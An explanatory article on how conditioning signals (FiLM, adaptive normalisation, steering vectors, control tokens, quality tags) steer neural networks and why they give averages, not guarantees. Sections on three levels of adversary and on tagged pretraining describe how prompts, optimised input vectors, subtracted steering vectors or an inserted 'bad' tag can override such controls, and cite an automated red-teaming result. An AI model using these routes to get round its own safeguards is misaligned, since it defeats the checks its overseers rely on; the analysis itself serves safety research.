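# How far external conditioning signals can control what a neural network does

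## What a conditioning signal is and what it could guarantee

A conditioning signal is an input to a neural network, separate from the data it processes, that is meant to control how the network behaves. An image generator may take random noise as its data and the class label "puppy" as its signal. A language model takes a conversation as its data, and its signal may be an instruction at the top, a label for the style the user wants, or a vector that an engineer adds to the model's internal activations. One set of weights can then replace many. *Feature-wise transformations* (2018), an introductory article in the online journal Distill, considers and rejects the alternative of training a separate network for every class of image. With thousands of classes, the number of parameters would become unmanageable, and if users could also choose size and colour, every combination would need its own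 network.

People may want a conditioning signal to produce a behaviour, such as answering in French, or to prevent one under all circumstances, including when a user tries hard to provoke it. A signal can be very good at producing behaviours but offer little assurance that a behaviour will never occur.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes the result on. The numbers its internal layers produce for a given input are the network's activations, and each of these numbers is a feature.

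Most current language models, and many generators of images and sound, are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of words in text, small patches in an image) and keeps a running vector for each token position, which every layer reads and adds to. This vector is the residual stream. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the step at layer $\ell$ is

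$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

The feed-forward part works on one position at a time, while attention carries information between positions. For each position, attention gives every position within reach a weight, with the weights summing to one, and adds the weighted average of their contents. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that in a language model, the positions within reach are the current one and all those before it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

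### Where a signal can enter

A conditional model is a network that takes data $x$ and a signal $c$ and computes $p(y \mid x, c)$, the probability of each output $y$ given both. For text, *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) expands this kind of probability into a product over tokens, with the same signal present at every step. A network whose output does not depend on $c$ also fits the formula, so how much $c$ controls the output depends on how it enters the network and how the network learned to use it in training.

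The simplest way to supply a conditioning signal is to add it to the input sequence as extra tokens, which can influence the rest of the sequence through attention. Prompts work this way, and so do control tokens, which are labels that developers place in the input during training so that users can later request the labelled kind of output. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, tried this in an image generator by appending the class label as an extra token to the sequence of image patches. Attention carries information from the label to the patches and also from the patches to the label's position, so the label's vector changes with the data.

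A signal can also rescale features. Feature-wise modulation (FiLM) computes two numbers for each feature from the signal and replaces the activations $h$ with

$$\gamma(c) \odot h + \beta(c),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Transformers often do this at the step that normalises activations, under the name adaptive layer normalisation.

Leaving out the multiplication gives $h + v(c)$, an added vector. Concatenation gives a layer the signal as extra entries in its input. *FiLM* (2017), the paper that named feature-wise modulation, points out that this is also equivalent to adding a vector. Multiplying the joined list by the layer's weights gives $W_h h + W_c c$, and the second term is a shift that depends on the signal. A steering vector also fits this form. It is a fixed direction that someone multiplies by a number, called the steering strength, and adds to a model's activations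 at run time.

Cross-attention keeps the signal in a separate sequence. Ordinary attention matches a query from one position against keys from others, then mixes their values. *Diffusion Transformers with Hybrid Conditioning for Structural Optimization* (2026) describes cross-attention as taking queries from the data tokens and keys and values from the signal tokens. Each part of an image can therefore draw on a different part of a long text description.

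The most far-reaching option is a hypernetwork, a second network that computes the main network's weights from the signal. *Conditional Neural Field based Reduced Order Model for Dynamic Ditching Load Prediction* (2026), which models the loads on an aircraft during an emergency landing on water, lists this option alongside concatenation and FiLM, and uses FiLM. For a layer with 1,152 features, FiLM needs 2,304 numbers computed from the signal, while a full square weight matrix has about 1.3 million. However, FiLM can change the layer's computation in fewer ways.

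Where the signal enters the network has measurable effects. Peebles and Xie trained the same large image generator with the signal in different places and compared the results using Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones (lower is better). After 400,000 training steps, the best scale-and-shift version had nearly half the distance of the extra-token version and needed slightly less computation. Cross-attention needed roughly 15% more computation and also did worse. However, the best version also started training with each block set to pass its input through unchanged, so the entry point may not account for the whole gap. The distance also measures the quality of a collection of images, not whether each image shows what was requested.

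A model can receive conditioning signals by more than one route. *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a music and sound generator that applies the desired duration as a global adjustment, by scale and shift. The text description enters through cross-attention, along with the duration again. To edit an existing recording, the model projects the reference audio and a mask marking what to replace into a vector that it adds to the hidden state of every block, so that this time-varying information enters moment by moment.

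Control also depends on whether ordinary input can disturb the signal on its way in. A control channel is a route into the network that carries the signal and that ordinary input text cannot write to. A prompt is not a control channel, because it shares its route with the rest of the conversation and a later sentence can imitate or contradict it. Text cannot change scale-and-shift numbers that depend on $c$ alone, or the signal tokens in a cross-attention route if those tokens never read the data. But text still affects whatever the signal acts on, so a signal can arrive intact and still make little difference. Suppose a signal shifts some feature by +2. If ordinary text leaves that feature at 1, the result is 3, but if unusual text has driven it to −10, the result is −8.

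### Signals from training and signals imposed later

Liang and colleagues sort control methods by when they act. Training-stage methods change the model's weights, while inference-stage methods keep the weights fixed and use prompts, change activations, or adjust the output probabilities as the model picks each token.

For judging what a signal can guarantee, it is more useful to draw a slightly different distinction, based on whether the network was trained with that kind of signal. The survey classes prompting as an inference-stage method, but developers routinely fine-tune chat models on instructions followed by suitable replies, so instructions are a familiar kind of input for those models. Steering vectors are unfamiliar, as are soft prompts, which are prefixes of freely optimised vectors that need not match any real tokens.

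When the training data paired a signal with a behaviour, training pushed the network towards that behaviour, and anyone with the data can look up what it was. Nothing in training determined what should happen when an engineer adds a vector at the twentieth layer of a finished network. The effect may be large and useful, but the engineer has to measure it, and the results cover only the inputs tested. Both kinds of signal are exposed to distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used to fit a method and the inputs it is later applied to. For a signal from training, the relevant input is the pair $(x, c)$ of text and signal, and the combination can be new even when each part is familiar.

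### Specifying, constraining and guaranteeing

A conditioning signal specifies a behaviour when it picks that behaviour out, and it constrains the network when it rules behaviours out. An ideal signal that specified French would also constrain, because making French certain rules out German. Real signals fall short of certainty. A signal that produces French in 99 replies out of 100 specifies the language fairly well, but it doesn't constrain the remaining reply, which could be in German, abusive or both.

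The survey by Liang and colleagues distinguishes "hard" control, which covers demands on form such as required keywords, forbidden terms or a set length, from "soft" control, which covers attributes such as sentiment, style and topic. "Hard" describes the demand, not how reliably a mechanism meets it. A signal that works through activations cannot rule out a token completely, because softmax uses exponentials, which are never zero, and so gives every token in the vocabulary some positive probability (rounding aside). A rule outside the network that deletes forbidden tokens before the model samples one brings their probability to zero, but only for those exact tokens.

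A constraint that relies on a signal must therefore allow some chance of failure, and small chances add up over a long output. If an unwanted word has probability 0.001 at each position, independently, the chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 tokens is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

An average effect is the difference that a signal makes to some score over a sample of inputs. A guarantee has another form. It names a set $X$ of inputs, a set $B$ of unwanted outputs and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and it asserts that

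$$P(y \in B \mid x, c) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X.$$

Suppose a signal lowers the rate of abusive replies from 10% to 0.1% over a test set of 1,000 prompts. The same average could equally come from a model that errs once in a thousand replies on every prompt or from one that errs every time on a single prompt and never on the other 999. In the second case, a user who wants an abusive reply needs only that one prompt. Control theory has terms for how control depends on the starting context. The reachable set contains the outputs that some allowed signal can produce from a given starting context, and the controllable set contains those it can produce from all starting contexts or a stated share of them.

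### Three levels of adversary

How large $X$ has to be depends on what an adversary can supply. The least privileged adversary can only write text, and may be the user or the author of a web page that the model reads. There are finitely many possible texts, but too many to try them all. A vocabulary of 32,768 tokens allows about $10^{18}$ different endings of just four tokens, so a search that finds no counterexample doesn't prove that none exists.

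An adversary with more access can insert vectors where token vectors would normally go and optimise them using the model's gradients, which show how the output changes with each number in the input. Every text is one such sequence of vectors, so a guarantee against all sequences of a given length would also cover all texts of that length. A failed attack with optimised vectors is weaker evidence than a guarantee, because the optimiser may have missed vectors that would break the model.

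The most privileged adversary can write to activations. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can do this. If the signal works by adding $\alpha v$ to the residual stream, this attacker can subtract it. With no limit on what they write, they can set the last vector before the output scores and so choose any output the final layer can express. No signal entering earlier could prevent this. A useful claim about this level of access has to limit the attacker, for instance to one direction at one layer, or to changes that leave the output fluent.

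### One slang word, two sources

The text-writing adversary has a natural hold over any model that must work out from context what sort of document it is continuing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, show this with a two-source example, which they use to motivate a language model that they pretrained with a control channel. A model learns from a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label for the source $f$, its best prediction is a weighted average,

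$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_f p(y \mid x, f)\, p(f \mid x).$$

Numbers make the effect plain. Let some slang word have probability 0.001 as the next token in encyclopedia text and 0.1 in forum text, and let the context so far suggest "forum" with probability 0.8. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.001 \approx 0.080.$$

If a signal fixes the source to "encyclopedia", the sum collapses to a single term and the prediction is 0.001, eighty times lower.

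Whoever writes the context controls the estimated probability of 0.8 that the text comes from a forum. Suppose the two sources were equally likely at the start, and one chatty sentence, four times as probable on a forum as in the other source, raised the estimate to 0.8. A second such sentence raises it to about 0.94, and the slang word's probability to about 0.094. If the signal fixes the source, the writer can no longer change the prediction this way, because $p(f \mid x)$ no longer appears in it.

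The signal removes one way for the context $x$ to influence the output, but others remain. The remaining term, $p(y \mid x, \text{encyclopedia})$, still depends on $x$, and the figure of 0.001 was a convenient assumption about it. Encyclopedias have articles about slang, and some of them quote forum posts. After three quoted posts, a fourth is likely, so a model that has learned its training data perfectly should raise the slang word's probability even with the signal set to "encyclopedia".

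Imperfect learning adds a second difficulty. Castillo and colleagues prove that a model reaches the lowest possible training loss exactly when its predictions match the data for every pair of context and signal in the training distribution. The result doesn't cover pairs outside that distribution. Two models could make the same predictions for every training pair, and so have identical losses, but differ on a pair absent from training. After a page of forum chatter labelled "encyclopedia", for example, one could give the slang word a probability of 0.001 and the other 0.08.

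Training constrains a model's predictions for rare pairs of signal and context little more than for pairs it never sees. Predicting a probability of 0.08 where 0.001 is right adds about 0.08 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) to the loss each time it happens. If the pair occurs at one token in a million, the average loss rises by less than a ten-millionth of a nat, so training hardly adjusts the weights to correct the error. This is a problem for using the signal as a safeguard, because it is needed in contexts that conflict with it, and ordinary documents seldom contain them.

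Uneven pairings of signals and content in the training data can also cause a network to misinterpret the signal. Liang and colleagues describe a case in which the positive-sentiment label appears mostly with science stories and the negative-sentiment label mostly with finance stories. A model may then associate sentiment with topic, so a request for cheerful finance news would conflict with what it learned.

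*Feature-wise transformations* reports an example from visual reasoning. The network receives a picture of simple solids, and a separate component converts a question about the picture into the conditioning signal, a set of scale-and-shift numbers. When asked what the big blue cylinder was made of, a combination of concepts absent from its training, the network wrongly answered "rubber". The experimenters then replaced the signal with the numbers for the big blue sphere, plus those for the big green cylinder, minus those for the big green sphere. Given the same picture, the network now correctly answered "metal". It was already able to answer correctly, but the original signal did not make it do so. The same arithmetic does not fix every such error.

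## Scaling and shifting internal features

The network that wrongly answered "rubber" received its question through the scale-and-shift layers that the *FiLM* paper introduced. A separate network, called the generator, reads the conditioning signal and outputs a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for each feature in certain layers of the network that processes the data. Training adjusts both networks together to reduce errors in the final answer, so nobody has to decide in advance what each scale or shift should do.

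Suppose a layer has the features $F = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and the generator outputs $\gamma = (0, -2, 3)$ and $\beta = (0, 0, -2)$. The layer then computes $\gamma F + \beta = (0, 2, -0.5)$. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, leaving $(0, 2, 0)$. Without modulation, the ReLU would have given $(2, 0, 0.5)$. The signal has switched off the first feature and negated the second, which now passes the ReLU. The third feature now passes only when it is above two thirds, because $3F_3 - 2$ must be positive.

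With a scale of zero, the result is $\beta$ for every possible $F$, so no input can send information through that feature at that layer. A shift can't guarantee this, because unusual input can overpower it. A scale close to zero also gives weaker protection, because a large enough feature value can overcome it. Even a scale of zero constrains only one feature at one layer. Other features may carry the same information, and in networks with residual connections a copy of the layer's input also bypasses the layer.

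In an image network, each feature is a map with one value for each location in a grid, and FiLM applies the same scale and shift to every value in a map. The signal therefore cannot directly pick out a location, such as the top left corner, but it can amplify a feature that responds to blue, which makes regions containing blue objects stand out. *FiLM* reports that the trained network's answers drew mostly on regions near the objects the question was about.

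### From normalisation to generated weights

As *Temporal FiLM* (Birnbaum, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) explains, FiLM grew out of normalisation, a step that keeps activations at a manageable size during training. Batch normalisation subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies the result by a learned $\gamma$ and adds a learned $\beta$. Conditional normalisation instead computes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from a signal. An early use was style transfer, in which the signal comes from a picture in the desired style and one set of weights can redraw a photograph in many styles.

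The normalising step turned out to be optional. *FiLM* reports no substantial loss of accuracy when the modulation is moved to other places in the network, including after a ReLU. However, normalising first limits how far the data can outweigh a shift. *A Unified Resolution-Conditioned Framework for Orthogonal Line-Scanning Image Fusion* (2026) applies FiLM after layer normalisation for a similar reason, so that modulation acts on features of a standard size whatever the input. Layer normalisation gives the $d$ features at one position a mean of zero and a variance of one, so no single feature can exceed $\sqrt{d-1}$. With 1,152 features the limit is about 34, so a feature can still far outweigh a shift of 2.

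Diffusion transformers, which generate images by removing noise over many steps, use adaptive layer normalisation. The version that worked best for Peebles and Xie also has a gate, a third number per feature. *Generating synthetic evolution of turbulent flames* (2026) applies the same method to simulated flames. If $S$ is either the attention or the feed-forward part of a block, the update is, in simplified form,

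$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha(c) \odot S\big(\gamma(c) \odot \mathrm{LN}(h) + \beta(c)\big),$$

where LN is layer normalisation and $\alpha$ is the gate. The gate starts training at zero, which is why each block initially passes its input through unchanged. The weights inside $S$ are the same for every signal, but a signal that sets the gate to zero removes the contribution of $S$ altogether.

A modulation layer is a control channel only if its generator computes the scales and shifts from the external signal alone. Birnbaum and colleagues instead compute them from the network's own activations, to carry information across long sequences. With a similar number of parameters, this raised a small network's accuracy at classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative from 78.1% to 95.6%. But because the activations depend on the review's text, whoever writes the review also influences the scales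 and shifts.

FiLM can also be written as a change to a layer's weights. *Compositional Motion Generation from Demonstration with Object-Centric Neural Fields* (2026) describes it this way. If the layer computes $Wh + b$, then

$$\gamma \odot (Wh + b) + \beta = (\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W)\,h + (\gamma \odot b + \beta),$$

so each scale multiplies a whole row of the weight matrix. This makes FiLM a restricted hypernetwork. Concatenation is more restricted still, because it amounts to a shift alone. *SMORE* (2026) uses a shift-only version and describes it as a hypernetwork that changes only the biases, which are the constants a layer adds. Tomada, Pichi and Rozza (2026), in *Meshless Latent Dynamics Models for Model Order Reduction*, call the three levels weak, strong and pure conditioning. For a layer with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, they compare as follows.

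| Conditioning | Computed before the activation function | Numbers the signal sets |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (concatenation, shift only) | $Wh + b(c)$ | $d$ |
| Strong (FiLM) | $\gamma(c) \odot Wh + b(c)$ | $2d$ |
| Pure (generated weights) | $W(c)h + b(c)$ | $d^2 + d$ |

These counts can exaggerate a hypernetwork's freedom, because a small signal cannot set thousands of numbers independently. Kirchmeyer, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to New Physical Systems via Context-Informed Dynamics Model*, compute all the weights of a physics model as

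$$\theta = \theta_c + W\xi,$$

where the signal $\xi$ has at most two entries. Every weight can change with the signal, but only within a plane fixed during training. To adapt the model to a new physical system, they keep $\theta_c$ and $W$ fixed and fit only $\xi$.

### What a per-feature operation cannot do

Each output of a FiLM layer depends on a single input feature, so no choice of scales and shifts can turn $(a, b)$ into $(b, a)$ or compute $a + b$. If no feature in the network represents colour, the layer cannot recover it. The next layer does mix features, but the signal cannot change the weights it uses. Rodriguez-Pardo, Chiani and colleagues (2025) chose a hypernetwork for this reason in *Neural Conditional Transport Maps*, where networks learn to transform one probability distribution into another at the lowest transport cost. They argue that different conditions may need mappings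 that feature modulation alone cannot produce.

Extra features can make up for this. Suppose an earlier layer produces two copies of each value, $(a, b, a, b)$, and the next layer adds the first two features together and the last two together. With the four scales set by the signal, the result is

$$(\gamma_1 a + \gamma_2 b,\; \gamma_3 a + \gamma_4 b).$$

Setting $\gamma = (0, 1, 1, 0)$ now swaps $a$ and $b$, and other choices of $\gamma$ reproduce any $2 \times 2$ matrix. This requires one scaled feature for each entry in the matrix.

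*The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (2023) proves that tuning only the normalisation parameters of a ReLU network with random, frozen weights can make it reproduce a target network exactly. If the target has $l$ layers of width $d$, a random network with $l'$ layers of width $d'$ is large enough when $d' \ge d$, $l' \ge 2l$ and $d'l' \ge 2d^2l$. For example, a random network with six layers of width 10,000 can reproduce a target with three layers of width 100, which has 30,000 weights.

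Random networks of ordinary size are also surprisingly adaptable. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, trained only the scales and shifts in deep image classifiers and left every other weight at its random starting value. The networks reached 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. On ImageNet, which has a thousand, their top five guesses included the right answer 32% of the time. Accuracy was far lower when the researchers instead trained the same number of randomly chosen parameters elsewhere in the networks. Training the scales and shifts effectively switched off about a third of the random features.

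In both cases, somebody chooses the scales and shifts directly for one task. A conditioned network also needs a generator that turns each signal into suitable values, and the theorem doesn't show that training will produce such a generator.

### Answering questions about pictures

*FiLM* tested its method on CLEVR, a dataset of about 700,000 questions about computer-generated pictures of simple solids. A question may ask how many green objects are the same size as a green metal block, and the answer is always one of 28 words. The generator was a recurrent network, which reads the question word by word and converts its final state into scales and shifts. The image network had four modulated blocks with 128 feature maps each, so the question reached it only as 1,024 numbers, a scale and a shift for each map.

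This network answered 97.7% of the test questions correctly. People scored 92.6%, and the best earlier method without additional supervision scored 95.5%. When the experimenters removed the modulation from all four blocks, accuracy on the validation questions was 21.4%. With modulation in the first block alone, accuracy was 97.3%, so 256 numbers were nearly always enough to specify what the network should compute.

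The learned scales ranged from −15 to 19. Many were close to zero, suppressing whole feature maps, and 36% were negative. To test how much the trained network depended on the scales, the experimenters replaced each one with its average over the training set, so it no longer varied with the question. Accuracy fell by 65.4 percentage points to roughly 32%, below the 41.8% achieved by a baseline that guesses from the question's category. Replacing the shifts in the same way lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point.

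A network can learn to solve CLEVR without conditional scaling. With every scale fixed at 1 from the start of training, the network learned to use the shifts instead and reached 95.9% accuracy, compared with about 97.4% for the full method. With every shift fixed at zero, it reached 96.9%. The drop of 65.4 points therefore reflects how one network learned to encode the question, and a network trained differently may rely on the scales and shifts differently. Scaling still helped, since the shift-only network made over 50% more errors than the full one.

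Limiting the scales also reduced accuracy. Keeping them between 0 and 1, as gates in many networks do, gave 95.9%, no better than no conditional scaling. Scales between −1 and 1 gave 96.3%, as did scales that could be large but had to be positive. The network seems to have benefited both from amplifying features strongly and from reversing their sign, although these differences are small.

A further experiment used people's free-form questions about CLEVR pictures, which included new words and concepts. The original network answered 56.6% of them correctly. The experimenters then trained only the generator on 18,000 such questions, and accuracy rose to 75.9%. The image network had not changed, so it could already do considerably more than the original signals had brought out.

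### How few numbers can carry the signal

Larger generators also make uneven use of their signals. In *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined six image generators that each receive a vector of 1,152 numbers, the sum of one vector for the class and one for the current denoising step. They measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors for different classes, where 1 means identical directions. It ranged from 0.90 in the original model by Peebles and Xie to more than 0.99 in three later ones.

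Conditioning signals with high cosine similarity can still produce different images. The vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because they share a large first entry. A linear map from signal to scales gives that entry the same effect in both cases, but the second entry can still produce any difference the map has learned. Pham and colleagues find that 15 to 20 entries account for most of the variation between classes.

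Pham and colleagues also set entries to zero in one of the later models. Removing the 448 smallest at every step barely changed the Fréchet distance, from 7.17 to 7.21. Removing 762, about two thirds, raised it to 9.22 and lowered the inception score, which is higher for recognisable and varied images, from 176 to 125. They describe quality at this level as largely intact, which seems to understate the loss. Removing just the eight largest entries raised the distance to 524, which means the images were ruined. If the network had lost only the class information, it should still have produced plausible images, so these entries must also have carried something else, perhaps the denoising step.

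In *Three Creates All*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced poor results to the signal that identifies the denoising step, not to the modulation layer. This signal is a single vector for each step, and every layer of the diffusion model computes its scales and shifts from it. Across a 121-step schedule, two directions accounted for 97% of the variation in these vectors, so they lay close to a plane. When a model generates an image in only a few large steps, each layer may need scales and shifts that no vector near that plane can produce.

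Cai and colleagues ran a generator for four steps and compared one layer's features with those from a 61-step run. Directly fitting that layer's scales and shifts brought the two sets of features much closer together. They then froze the generator and learned a separate vector for each layer and each step, typically training fewer than 0.2% as many parameters as the full model has. They report that this closed much of the quality gap between lightweight methods and those that retrain most of the network.

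### New pairings of familiar colours and shapes

A variant of CLEVR tests whether a signal still works when it combines familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way. In condition A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. Condition B swaps the two palettes, and spheres can have any colour in both. Training on condition A therefore covers all eight colours and all three shapes, but only 16 of the 24 possible colour-shape pairs.

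The *FiLM* network scored 98.3% on new questions from condition A and 75.6% on condition B. A competing model, which assembled a program from separate modules and was trained with extra information about the reasoning steps, dropped from 96.6% to 73.7%. No cube in condition A is cyan, so a network can reduce its training loss by learning that rule, which is wrong in condition B.

The experimenters tried to repair the signal with the vector arithmetic that had corrected "rubber" to "metal". If the generator's output were simply a colour part $u$ plus a shape part $v$, the arithmetic for a question about cyan cubes would give

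$$(u_{\text{cyan}} + v_{\text{sphere}}) + (u_{\text{brown}} + v_{\text{cube}}) - (u_{\text{brown}} + v_{\text{sphere}}) = u_{\text{cyan}} + v_{\text{cube}},$$

which is the signal the generator should have produced.

The method applied to only a third of the questions in condition B. Accuracy on those questions rose from 71.5% to 80.7%, which brought the overall figure to 78.8%. The same image network answered more questions correctly when it received a better signal, so some of the errors came from the generator. But almost a fifth of the answers to the adjusted questions were still wrong. The generator's output may not divide neatly into colour and shape, or the image network may have features that respond to particular pairs of colour and shape. In the second case, arithmetic on the questions might not help.

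Training on 30,000 examples from condition B raised accuracy there to 96.9%, but accuracy on condition A fell to 80.8%. The network learned the new pairs partly at the expense of the old ones. So even when the signals for "cyan" and "cube" each work reliably, their combination needs its own test, and further training can invalidate earlier test results.

### Flexible conditioning away from the training data

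Recent work in physics simulation suggests that a full hypernetwork may not always be the best choice, even when there is enough compute for one and although a layer can do more when the signal sets more of its weights. Tomada and colleagues study models that compress the state of a physical system into a short vector, predict how that vector changes over time, and use it as the signal for a network that reconstructs the full state. Small errors in the vector build up as the model predicts further ahead, so it matters how strongly the network reacts to them.

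A Lipschitz constant limits how much an error in the signal can change the output. If the constant is 5, an error of 0.01 can change the output by at most 0.05, whatever the signal was. Tomada and colleagues derive tighter limits for weak conditioning than for more expressive kinds. The limits differ because a scale multiplies the feature, so the effect of an error in the scale grows with the feature's size. An error of 0.01 in a shift moves any feature by 0.01, but the same error in a scale moves a feature of size 100 by 1. They also prove that weak conditioning can approximate the required functions as closely as desired, given a large enough network. The looser limits for more expressive conditioning allow larger errors in the output, but experiments are needed to find out whether those errors occur.

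Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional neural field for spatial dimension reduction of turbulence data*, compared two kinds of conditioning on simulated turbulence. Their network takes a location and returns the flow velocity there. The conditioning signal is a short vector that selects one snapshot of the flow. In one version, which they call FiLM even though it has no scaling, the signal only shifts features. In the other, the signal also changes the weights. They trained on snapshots from the first 100 seconds of a simulation and tested on the next 50 seconds.

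Guo and colleagues kept the network fixed and searched for the signal that best reproduced each test snapshot. The remaining error therefore indicates how closely the network can reproduce a flow that wasn't in its training data, or at least how close their search could get. With signals of 128 numbers, changing the weights gave an error of 0.21% on the training snapshots, compared with 1.37% for shifts alone. On the later snapshots, shifts did better, with an error of 3.10% compared with 3.61% for changed weights. The same pattern held when both versions had equal numbers of parameters. Guo and colleagues attribute it to the more flexible network being more sensitive to its signal.

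Shifts did not always do better than changed weights. On pressure fluctuations at a wall, a much harder dataset, both versions failed on later snapshots, with errors of about 100% or more. Dividing the wall into patches, each with its own signal, reduced the errors to 8.72% for changed weights and 9.49% for shifts, a far larger effect than the choice between the two versions.

The content of the signal can also make a network less adaptable. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) trains a hypernetwork on ARC-1D, a set of puzzles in which a hidden rule transforms a row of coloured cells. The hypernetwork takes a few solved examples and generates the weights of a small network that applies the rule to new rows. Some versions also received a label identifying the rule. The label improved results on the 14 training rules but worsened them on combinations of those rules and on rules withheld from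 training. A likely explanation is that the hypernetwork came to rely on the label instead of inferring the rule from the examples. No label from training fits a new rule, but the examples still show how it works.

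## Control tokens learned in training

In the puzzle experiment, the experimenters attached rule labels to training examples. Developers of language models can label text in the same way by putting a code in front of each document, such as "Reviews" before a product review, and training the model to predict the document's tokens as usual. Because the code comes first, the model can lower its loss by learning what kind of text tends to follow each code. After training, a user supplies a code and the model continues with text of that kind.

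Using control tokens requires no change to the network. A token affects the output only because it repeatedly appeared next to one kind of text in the training data.

### Codes taken from the source of the text

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a language model with 1.63 billion parameters in this way. For each training text $x$ with code $c$, training lowers

$$-\log p(x \mid c) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c),$$

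where $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. An ordinary language model has to pick the first word of a document without any information about what kind of document it is. Here the code influences even that word.

The training data was 140 GB of text, including Wikipedia in four languages, books from Project Gutenberg, posts from 45 Reddit communities, news, Amazon reviews, translations and question-answer pairs. The source of each text determined its control code, so nobody had to label the data by hand. Keskar and colleagues split the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the code at the start of each one, so every part of a long book carries its code.

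Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a scream and a spider when it had the code for horror stories, and a satisfied customer's review when it had the code for reviews. Users can add a second code to the first, such as a rating for a review. With a rating of 5.0, the model praised a hair product, and with a rating of 1.0, it complained about a flimsy case. A few codes specify a task, such as translation.

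Web addresses gave the finest control. Many training documents began with the address they came from, and users could invent new addresses in the same format. Keskar and colleagues made up a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year. The model wrote about George W. Bush for 2007, Barack Obama for 2014 and Donald Trump for 2018.

All of this evidence consists of samples. *CTRL* does not report how often each code produced the requested kind of text, so the samples show that codes can specify a style or topic but not how reliably they do so.

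### Tags for good and bad sentences

A text's source is only loosely related to whether anyone would want a model to imitate it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) instead labelled text by quality during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of general text. An automatic scorer rated every sentence, or every line of computer code. Segments that reached a threshold got a "good" tag in front, and the rest got a "bad" tag. Tagging individual segments worked substantially better than tagging whole documents.

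They ran the experiment for three separate aims: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information such as phone numbers, and writing Python that follows a standard style guide. Each model was small, with 124 million parameters, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens.

To generate text, the experimenters supply the good tag and let the model continue. But the model has also learned to predict the tags, so after a few sentences it could produce a bad tag and then write text to match. Korbak and colleagues prevented this in their experiments on offensive text and personal information by setting the probability of both tags to zero during generation. Part of the control therefore comes from a rule outside the network. The rule also leaves every generated sentence after the first without a tag, although only 1% of training sentences lacked one.

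Training with tags reduced the average toxicity score by about 92%, from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011. The score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a sample is toxic, averaged over 4,096 samples generated without a prompt. Measures of the worst samples also improved by about an order of magnitude. However, the same classifier had also tagged the training data, so both scores omit any kind of abuse it fails to recognise.

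Training with tags reduced capability only slightly for ordinary language. The tagged models predicted the last word of a passage slightly better than ordinary models did, and after further training they came closest to ordinary models on a set of language-understanding tests. Their output was somewhat less varied. Capability fell more for Python, where the tagged models solved fewer programming problems than ordinary models did.

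Korbak and colleagues then tested the models against an adversary that could only write text, a language model called InstructGPT. In each round, InstructGPT received four prompts from a pool, selected to favor those that had drawn the worst replies, and wrote 20 more. After ten rounds, models trained with tags still scored up to ten times better than ordinary models on offensive text and personal information. But their scores got worse each round, with no sign of levelling off. The good tag made bad output harder to provoke, but the researchers found no limit to how much of it a more persistent attacker could get.

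Unlikelihood training uses no tags and directly lowers the probability of the tokens in bad sentences. In these tests, it was by far the most robust method against prompts meant to provoke offensive text, but the least robust for personal information.

Tags also work better when they are used from the start of training. On personal information, where lower scores are better, a model trained with tags throughout scored 0.0013, while one trained normally on the first half of the data scored 0.0018. Under attack, a model trained with tags only in later training did as badly after one round as the fully tagged model did after ten.

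### Why labelled bad text can be worth keeping

Korbak and colleagues also tried deleting bad text instead of tagging it. They discarded the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the remaining ones to keep the amount of training equal. Deletion was the best or second-best method at reducing unwanted output, and it resisted the adversarial prompts about as well as tagging. But on personal information and Python style, it reduced general capability more than any other method. Korbak and colleagues measured this by how far a model's output differed from that of a much larger reference model, which was GPT-3 for ordinary text and a Codex model for Python. On offensive text, tagging reduced unwanted output more than deletion and preserved more general capability.

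One reason to tag bad text instead of deleting it is that it often contains useful material. A rude forum post may explain correctly how to fix a printer, and badly formatted code may still run. Deleting whole documents removes these good parts too. With tags, the model can learn facts, grammar and programming from all of the text, and still learn to associate the offensive parts with the tag for bad text.

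Tagging individual sentences also gives the model practice with contexts that mix good and bad text. If a thread contains an insult tagged bad, followed by a calm reply tagged good, the model learns what a good sentence looks like after an insult, which is the situation an attacker creates. Filtering out the thread would remove that example. The practice should help when the prompt is hostile, but the experiment doesn't confirm this because filtering held up well enough in the attacks.

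Python was a partial exception, because deletion reduced style violations more than tagging did and was the only method that matched ordinary training on programming problems when the model had 100 attempts at each. Deletion also has an advantage that average scores don't measure. A model trained on both tags has learned to write bad text when given the bad tag, so anyone who can insert that tag can request such text.

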